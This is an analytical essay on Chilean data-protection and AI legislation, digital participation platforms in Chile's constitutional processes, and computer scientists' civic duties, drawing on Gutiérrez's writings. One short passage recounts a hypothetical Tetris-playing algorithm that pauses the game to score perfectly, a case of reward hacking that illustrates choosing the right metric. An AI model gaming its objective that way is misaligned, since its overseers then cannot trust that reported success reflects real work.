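4. Promote other ways of governing data in organisations, communities and government.
5. Develop tools and models that avoid the problems of the big companies' centralised systems.
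6. Care about the workers whom the data economy leaves worse off.

Most of this is advice to individuals, but a reader who notices that her phone records her location still cannot change the contract. A programmer who builds an alternative to a social network will find few users unless the old network has to let people take their data with them. Both depend on his third suggestion, law, which he discusses least. He sets regulation aside in the essay as having only recently begun to cover human data. The essay does not discuss Chile's data protection law or its AI bill, so the comparison with them that follows does not report his opinion.

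### The data protection law

Chile's Law 21.719 (2024) regulates what companies and public bodies may do with personal data and creates an agency to oversee them. It gives people the right to see, correct and delete data held about them, and to take a copy elsewhere. As written, the law answers many of Gutiérrez's questions at the personal level and some of those about organisations. It was to take effect on 1 December 2026, with the agency in operation by 1 June. In *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, Marusic (2026) reported in August that the agency still did not exist. Associations of large companies were asking for a postponement, arguing that they lacked legal certainty without the agency.

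The government agreed to seek a delay. According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), the Senate's constitution committee voted unanimously in October to take up a bill that would delay the law by a year without changing the duties in it. Felipe Harboe, a former senator, urged the committee to phase the law in and keep its substantive rules in force. In November, Congress approved a somewhat shorter delay, with a new starting date of 15 October 2027, as 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reports. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) adds that the government will name the agency's councillors early and expects that, before the law takes effect, they will set criteria for applying it.

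The companies had a point, because an agency's guidance often determines what a general duty means in practice. But their duties stayed the same, so they could have kept preparing. The uncertainty arose because the state missed its own deadline. The El Mostrador column *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) accepts the extra ten and a half months if the government uses them to appoint the council, set up the agency and publish its guidance on time. It also says that impact assessments, in which an organisation examines the risks of what it plans to do with data, should not wait for the agency.

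The postponement bill also proposed to enlarge the agency's council from three members to five. The president names them, and two thirds of the senators in office must agree, which in effect requires support from more than one political camp. The council can judge whether a clinic handled a test result lawfully. Gutiérrez raised a different question about COVID-19, which was whether Chile should open hospital data to researchers, and for which purposes. *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) mentions a separate bill, Boletín 17.590-05, to create a national system of data management, which, judging by its name, is also mainly about means rather than purposes.

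### The AI bill

Chile has not yet decided how to regulate AI. Members of Congress introduced a bill in April 2023 (Boletín 15.869-19), President Gabriel Boric's government introduced another in May 2024 (Boletín 16.821-19), and the Chamber of Deputies merged the two before sending them to the Senate. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) describes the merged bill, which, like the European Union's AI law, sorts systems by risk. Its four levels are unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk, and riskier systems would carry heavier duties. The bill would ban social scoring, harmful manipulation of behaviour and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric recognition in public places. Systems for education, employment, health and public order would face strict limits. A public body would audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, about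 1.4 million US dollars in December 2026.

With these bans, Chilean legislators come closest to addressing Gutiérrez's question about ends, because they rule out certain purposes however well a company manages its data. His examples in the Los Lagos talk included social credit and the manipulation of voters. The ban on manipulation is narrower than his worry, though, because it would not cover the midnight discount on the tent unless somebody could show that the discount did harm.

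The Science Ministry under Boric defended regulation because, it said, important sectors increasingly use AI, AI puts fundamental rights at risk, and Chile should follow international standards. Amunátegui and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician at the Catholic University, share the concern for rights but think the regulation's design is wrong. A general-purpose model has no single function to classify it by, since the same model can summarise a contract or rank job applicants. They argue that a single framework for such different systems regulates some too much and others too little. They add that Europe already had strong data protection and cybersecurity rules to build on, while Chile has a small industry and fewer resources for supervision. They would prefer to leave regulation to each sector, drop the risk categories and set technical standards for how developers build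 models.

Their objection about general-purpose models is strong against duties on developers, who cannot foresee every use, but weaker against duties on users. An employer who ranks applicants with a model knows what the model is being used for, and the bill covers those who deploy AI as well as those who supply it. Another complaint they record, that the definitions of unacceptable and high risk are too broad, came partly from Amazon, one of the data companies on Gutiérrez's list. The complaint may still be right, but Amazon has an obvious interest in narrower definitions.

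The government of José Antonio Kast wants a different law. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, calls the Boric bill "incongruent" and too focused on prevention and prohibition, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026); the government prefers to encourage investment, as the United States and Singapore do. In Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), she calls the choice between innovation and safety a false one and argues that a country that doesn't experiment is only a passenger. Experts reply in Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) that the hard part will be cutting bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

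Her draft met resistance inside the government too. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) describes technical, legal and fiscal objections from the president's advisers and two ministries, including Finance. One proposal would have let technology firms write off the full cost of their investments at once, and critics objected to its cost to the treasury. In early November the Senate's committee on science and the future, tired of waiting for her text, unanimously approved the existing bill in general and set 4 December as the deadline for amendments.

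The government filed its replacement for the AI bill that day. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe a framework law that would let people develop and use AI without prior authorisation. It would focus on the state's own use of AI and leave penalties to general and sector-specific laws. Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works remain open for debate.

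The two texts differ on Gutiérrez's question of who decides. Under the Boric bill, legislators decide in advance that some uses are unacceptable and others need supervision. Under the replacement, whoever builds or uses a system decides first, and courts and sector regulators step in if the system breaks another law. The data protection law would therefore matter more under the replacement, because it would apply to AI systems that misuse personal data, but it will not be in force until October 2027.

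Neither approach settles much internationally. According to CNN Chile's summary, the Boric bill applies to Chilean suppliers and users of AI and to foreign ones domiciled in Chile. It might therefore not cover a company that serves Chileans entirely from abroad.

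## Can digital technology do the work of democracy, and what do computer scientists owe the public?

Gutiérrez wants communities to make decisions about data together, so they need a good way to do it. In late 2019 several people in Chile thought software could provide one. The protests that began on 18 October had two main aims, according to Reveles Vázquez (2025), in *La confrontación por el cambio constitucional en Chile*: to end social inequality and the legacy of the dictator Augusto Pinochet. Both aims contributed to the demand to replace the 1980 constitution. Fundación Progresa's *Informe Progresista N°001 Plebiscito de salida* (2022) recounts that almost all the parties signed an agreement on 15 November, and that on 25 October 2020 Chileans voted on whether to start the constitutional process. In the meantime people met in *cabildos*, or local assemblies, and could send in their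 views through websites.

In *La tentación tecnológica*, Gutiérrez tests such websites against five criteria for a democratic decision, which he takes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl and calls a good minimum. Every member of the group should have an equal and effective chance to make their views known, to vote, and to learn about the alternatives within a reasonable time. Only the members should choose what the group discusses and how. The fifth criterion extends these rights to all adults.

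### Participation, voting and understanding

Gutiérrez grants that technology, in theory, gives everyone a chance to be heard. He asks how a man in Punta Arenas, in Chile's far south, can learn the views of a woman in Arica, in the far north. Video calls are part of the answer. In late 2021, 578 adults from every region used them to discuss the country's political system.

But he doubts that many people would listen, because attention on social networks follows a power law, like the use of words: everyone knows a few words, and hardly anyone knows most of the rest. Suppose the audience of the r-th most popular account is proportional to 1/r. Among a million accounts, the top thousand then get about 52 per cent of all the attention. The account in the middle gets one five-hundred-thousandth of what the top account gets. (He gives no figures himself.)

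A designer can avoid this by showing every contribution to the same number of randomly chosen readers. Gutiérrez also worries that governments will not act on what people send in, and a designer cannot make them do so. He thinks this problem is worse in Chile, where he says the elites have never regarded the people as equals.

He is more sceptical about voting. Online voting would help people who live far from a polling station or can't easily leave home. In the Chilean newsletter *Periscopio Semanal #136*, the writer opposed electronic voting even though their own mother was too ill to go out and vote in the presidential election of November 2025. Gutiérrez says nobody can establish identity or rule out manipulation online. The hard part is combining secrecy with proof. A bank can send a customer a record of every payment, but an election authority can't give a voter a receipt that shows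 her choice, because she could then sell her vote, or a relative could demand to see it.

"Impossible" is too strong, though. Estonia has let people vote online since 2005 with a national digital identity card. A voter who has been pressured can vote again later, and only the last vote counts. Malicious software on the voter's computer is still a risk, but it matters less when the stakes are lower, as in the electronic voting inside the University of Chile that Revista Bits de Ciencia later covered.

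Gutiérrez thinks technology helps most with understanding, and mentions voting advice applications, which let people compare candidates' programmes. But people need time and education to use them, and campaigns can send each group a different, even contradictory, message. In Chile's 2021 presidential race, people spread disinformation through WhatsApp groups and deliberately blocked rival campaigns' groups. AI chatbots have since partly solved the education problem, because they can explain a pension bill at whatever level the reader wants. Readers still need time, though, and campaigns can use the same software to write misleading messages.

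### Chilecracia

A few days after the protests began, the Chilean researcher and entrepreneur César Hidalgo launched Chilecracia, a website billed as a way to rank citizens' demands and help build the solutions the country needed. Visitors saw two proposals at a time and chose which should have priority, and the site combined everyone's choices into a ranking.

Critics attacked the site's ranking and its sampling, since visitors were self-selected. Gutiérrez says that the algorithm ranked a new constitution rather low, contrary to what everyone could observe. A column published by CIPER, a Chilean investigative outlet, accused the site of forcing people to choose between options that weren't mutually exclusive. Hidalgo replied that the instruction video explained this within its first thirty seconds. He also said that the column called the site immoral for a choice the site had never offered,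 and that the column's author had a conflict of interest, having worked at the company Datawheel.

Hidalgo's reply about exclusive options is fair. Someone who puts pensions ahead of a new constitution hasn't rejected the constitution. The reply also weakens Gutiérrez's best example, because the roughly 78 per cent of voters who supported a new constitution in October 2020 could still have ranked it low among their priorities. Many people may have wanted a new constitution mainly as a means to better pensions. If so, they would choose pensions over the constitution every time. The ranking could then be an accurate record of people's choices and still a bad guide to what the country should do first.

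The list of proposals also affects the result. A simple rule would score each proposal by the average percentage of people who prefer it to each of the others, though Chilecracia may have used a different rule. Suppose a new constitution beats cheaper metro fares by 55 to 45 and school sports by 90 to 10, but loses to higher pensions by 40 to 60. Cheaper fares tie with pensions and beat sports by 75 to 25. The constitution scores (55 + 90 + 40)/3, or about 62, and cheaper fares score (45 + 75 + 50)/3, or about 57.

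Now the designers replace the one pension proposal with three equally popular ones. The constitution scores (55 + 90 + 40 + 40 + 40)/5 = 53, and fares score (45 + 75 + 50 + 50 + 50)/5 = 54. Fares are ahead, although nobody has changed their mind. A better rule could avoid this reversal, for instance by using only the direct contest between the two, but it could not rank a proposal missing from the list.

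The other platforms on Gutiérrez's list differ mainly in who ran them. Former president Ricardo Lagos had set up a site to collect "ideas and dreams" for a constitution. President Michelle Bachelet's government combined digital tools with meetings. Under her plan, quoted in CEP (2017), a publication of a Chilean think tank, civic education would come first, followed by dialogues from March 2016 in communes, provinces and regions, and she would receive a national summary by October. In December 2019 the association of municipalities held a consultation with digital voting on a scale new to Chile. The government at the time opened a site for "social listening". It had earlier described its planned dialogues as a way to channel discontent and contain the crisis, which is a different purpose from letting people decide.

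### Control of the agenda

Gutiérrez considers the agenda the most important of Dahl's criteria and the reason politics will always need human debate. He merges two arguments here.

One of them is about ability. To set an agenda, a person has to combine considerations of different kinds, and he thought computers were still very bad at that, perhaps because of some fundamental limit. He compares it to planning a life, where someone weighs love for her parents, the job market, her health, her desires and her long-term plans without a fixed set of options. This was reasonable in 2020 but is out of date. By late 2026, anybody can describe such a situation to an AI model and get a sensible list of priorities, with reasons that take account of money, family and time. AI agents also break long projects into parts and decide what order to do them in. Whatever limits remain, they don't support the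 claim that machines can't combine different kinds of considerations.

The other argument is that citizens are entitled to set the agenda. Dahl's criterion is about who has the right to choose, so a machine that drew up a better agenda than any parliament would still fail it if citizens couldn't change the result. This argument doesn't depend on what AI can do, and it allows citizens a good deal of help. They already leave most of the agenda to parties, and they could ask an AI model for a draft as long as they could add items, remove them and stop using the model. Gutiérrez accepts this kind of help, since he says platforms may at most assist in carrying out parts of the process.

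Experiments with AI since he wrote support both parts of this claim. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers described their Habermas Machine in *Science*. It reads a small group's written opinions on a policy question, drafts a statement the members might all accept, and revises it after they criticise it. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators somewhat more often than not. That is a real gain for participation, and more than Gutiérrez expected from software, but the researchers supplied the questions.

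Hidalgo went further in a 2018 talk, proposing that each citizen have a software agent that learns her views and could vote on laws for her. He, Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi later tested how well language models predict individual Brazilians' policy choices. The models did better than a rule that assumed people always side with the candidate closest to their declared politics. The policies came from the programmes of the two main presidential candidates, so here too the citizens did not set the agenda.

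Summaries raise the same problem less visibly. When thousands of people write in their own words, somebody has to sort their texts into themes before a committee can discuss them. A language model can do this in minutes. If it files a demand for water rights under "environment", the committee on property may never see it, and the people who wrote in will not know why. Publishing the original texts along with the themes would at least let them check how their texts were sorted.

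Chile then tried two different rules with similar technology. In the first constitutional process, a proposal that gathered 15,000 signatures on the Constitutional Convention's website had to go before its members for debate, so citizens could put a new subject on the agenda. In the second process, in 2023, universities built the web platform and ran four kinds of participation. But as Secretaría de Participación Ciudadana's *Informe Participacion Ciudadana* explains, popular initiatives now had to propose amendments to particular articles of a draft that a commission of experts had already written. This supports Gutiérrez, because people had a website both times but the rules gave them much less say over the subject in the second process.

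The first process also supports his complaint about rulers who ignore what they receive. The proposal with the most signatures, about 60,000, would have protected workers' individual ownership of their pension savings, and a committee of the Convention voted it down. The committee had the right to reject it, since signatures showed how many people supported a proposal but not how many opposed it. Still, the signatories had reason to question the purpose of their participation.

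### Citizens and experts

Gutiérrez thinks many people don't accept the last criterion, inclusion, even though it sounds obvious. They believe political problems have become so complex that experts should decide, using citizens' "inputs", a word he recognises from business. Consultation platforms suit this belief, and their owners can present them as democracy itself.

He recalls that women had no say in national politics until 1949, and says that Chile included all adults only from 1950. But people who couldn't read were excluded until a reform in 1970. This correction helps his argument, because a platform that replaced ordinary voting would again exclude people for lacking a skill. Experts still have a role. Someone has to estimate what a pension promise will cost, for example, and citizens need that estimate to make up their own minds. But they should be able to reject the experts' preferred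 plan after reading the estimate.

### Convincing the losers

After starting with procedure, Gutiérrez ends by discussing what democracy is for. He quotes a saying that the purpose of a voting system is not to name the winner but to convince the loser, and credits it to "Dan Wallace" of Princeton. He almost certainly means Dan Wallach, a voting security specialist who taught for many years at Rice University. Wallach earned his doctorate at Princeton, which may explain the mistaken affiliation.

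Gutiérrez extends the saying from voting to democracy as a whole, arguing that citizens should be convinced that everyone took the decision together and should then make it their own. Lawyers call this the legitimacy of the law. He says that Chile's rulers had never tried to bring it about, and that people complained that nobody listened until protesters broke things. He considers legitimacy a political problem that technology cannot solve. He cites the philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as a way of life rather than machinery, and adds that each generation has to create it again.

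The extension is much harder to satisfy than the original saying. A voting system convinces a loser if she can check that she lost, which is partly a technical matter. Chilean polling officials hold up paper ballots and read them aloud, so a suspicious party can send someone to watch. But a loser who trusts the count completely may still not accept the decision as her own, because she thinks the law is unjust. In a democracy she is entitled to campaign against it immediately.

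Chile's constitutional process shows the difference. Plataforma Contexto's *Sistematización Análisis y Lecciones del Proceso Constituyente de Chile* (2022) notes that support for the process was high at the start but its result was widely rejected, although the Convention had equal numbers of women and men, seats reserved for indigenous peoples, and independent members. About 62 per cent voted against the text in September 2022. The losers accepted the count the same evening, so the voting system met Wallach's standard. But the meetings, signatures and websites had not led most voters to regard the text as theirs. In December 2023, voters also rejected a second text, written by a more conservative body.

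These defeats fit Gutiérrez's view that platforms can't create legitimacy. They also pose a problem for his argument, because the first process offered far more participation than the governments he criticised had offered, and it still failed. People may reject a text because they dislike what it says, even if the drafters listened well.

### The duties of people who build technology

Gutiérrez argues that computer scientists have a duty to warn and educate the public about the reach and limits of digital technology, because they know better than most people what software cannot do. He also wants developers to do more than build friendly, accessible platforms. They should study manipulation and give ordinary citizens tools against those with more economic, cultural or technological power. His reason is that the decisions people encode in a system remain their own. By contrast, *Nuevas agencias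 sociales y políticas* (Castillo and Briones, 2024) describes the digital platforms of the 2022 process as a new kind of social agency. But only a platform's makers and owners can be held responsible for its effects, including those nobody intended.

An example from Gutiérrez's own faculty illustrates the duty to design well. In Cuadernos de Beauchef's *La ética como el centro de la IA* (2024), for which he sat on the editorial committee but wrote nothing, Johnny Godoy, Camilo Carvajal Reyes and Felipe Urrutia imagine an algorithm rewarded for surviving as long as possible in Tetris. If it can pause the game, it can get a perfect score without learning to play. They conclude that ethics helps engineers choose the right thing to measure. A consultation site has the same problem if its owners judge it by the number of clicks. They could double the clicks by shortening the questions and still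 not know whether any minister had read an answer.

Later, in *Colonialismo de Datos*, Gutiérrez added tools that leave people in control of their data. TVN's *Entrevista* (2026) presents one such tool from his university, the University of Chile. It is called dashAI, a free, open-source platform that lets people train and use AI models while their data stay on their own computer. People still need time and skill to use it, which is a good reason to pair tools with education, as Gutiérrez does.

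### Scientists under the dictatorship

*Ciencias, golpe de Estado y dictadura en Chile*, Gutiérrez's historical essay on science after the coup of 1973, describes what scientists did when acting well was very risky, though it sets out no duties for computer scientists. Some denounced the repression publicly from the first days, several of them in letters to the journal *Nature*. Others hid people, found them jobs or removed compromising items from their papers, even for colleagues whose politics they didn't share. Some preferred not to know, or said that the victims must have done something, and some informed on colleagues. According to figures published in 1975, four universities lost about 5,000 academics in total. At the University of Chile's science faculty, 60 of about 123 academics left the country.

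He judges institutions more harshly than frightened individuals. The regime had silenced the scientific societies. The Academy of Sciences, the only one it permitted, chose to ignore the persecuted, and its president told foreign colleagues that low salaries were the main reason for the exodus. Gutiérrez also records that in 1981 the regime abolished the professional associations that had supervised their members' work, and professional ethics became a private matter. After that, an engineer who objected to an order had no body of colleagues to appeal to.

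The essay also helps explain his distrust of experts. In 1972 around 3,000 scientists and technicians took part in the regional stages of a national congress on science policy. After the coup, he writes, technocrats and economists took over decisions about science policy, and scientists came to limit their criticism to technical questions within their own fields.

Computing was useful to both sides. Juan Álvarez Rubio, a colleague with whom Gutiérrez has written on the history of computing, tells this story in *Computadores*, which appeared in the same issue as the essay on technological temptation. He reports that a computer produced the regime's list of 11,826 prisoners in November 1973, sorted by sex and nationality, and that border officials later used terminals to keep exiles out. Meanwhile, the Vicaría de la Solidaridad, the Catholic Church's human rights office, needed to organise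 thousands of reports of abuse.

In 1979 an engineer wrote a system for the Vicaría, which rented time on an IBM 370/145 at the University of Chile and printed its first lists in clandestine night sessions. One source says the secret police had acquired the same model. A student who improved the system kept the description in his thesis general, mainly to avoid reprisals. In 1985 the intelligence services murdered José Manuel Parada, the head of the Vicaría's computing unit. These cases show that a programmer's choice of whom to work for can matter a great deal, but also that a society relying on such choices alone expects people to take risks like these.

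### Employers, markets and the law

A programmer who refuses an order at a data company today risks her job, not her life, but that risk is enough to make individual duty a weak protection. Suppose her manager wants a feature that steers users towards a purchase. If she refuses, a colleague can build it. If the whole company refuses, a competitor may build it and take the customers, and Gutiérrez's appeal to conscience does not address this competition.

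Good conduct sometimes benefits the employer too. Godoy and his colleagues mention that researchers at Chile's Center for Mathematical Modeling removed patients' personal details from clinical texts and found that their model then worked better on new cases. Employers need no persuading when good conduct improves the product, but the question is more difficult when manipulation makes money.

Law can help there, because it binds the competitor too and lets the programmer tell her manager that the feature is illegal. Gutiérrez's 2024 call for regulation therefore answers the objection in principle, but he does not say how the law should protect an employee who speaks out, or what should replace the professional associations whose abolition he regrets. Congress has also postponed Chile's new data protection law, so the older Law 19.628 still applies, without a dedicated agency to enforce it.

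In the meantime, the duty to warn falls most heavily on people who can do so with little risk to themselves. Most of Gutiérrez's readers are probably academics and students, and a full professor can criticise Google without its permission. The Indian-American engineer Nitesh Chawla argued for a similar role in *Nitesh Chawla, ingeniero y académico*, an interview with Aravena (2026) before a visit to Chile in October. He wants academia at the centre of the debate on AI, and an evidence-based framework for frontier systems before anyone deploys them. Academics can supply that evidence only if companies let them examine the systems, and a company that expects an unwelcome result has little reason to do so unless the law requires it.
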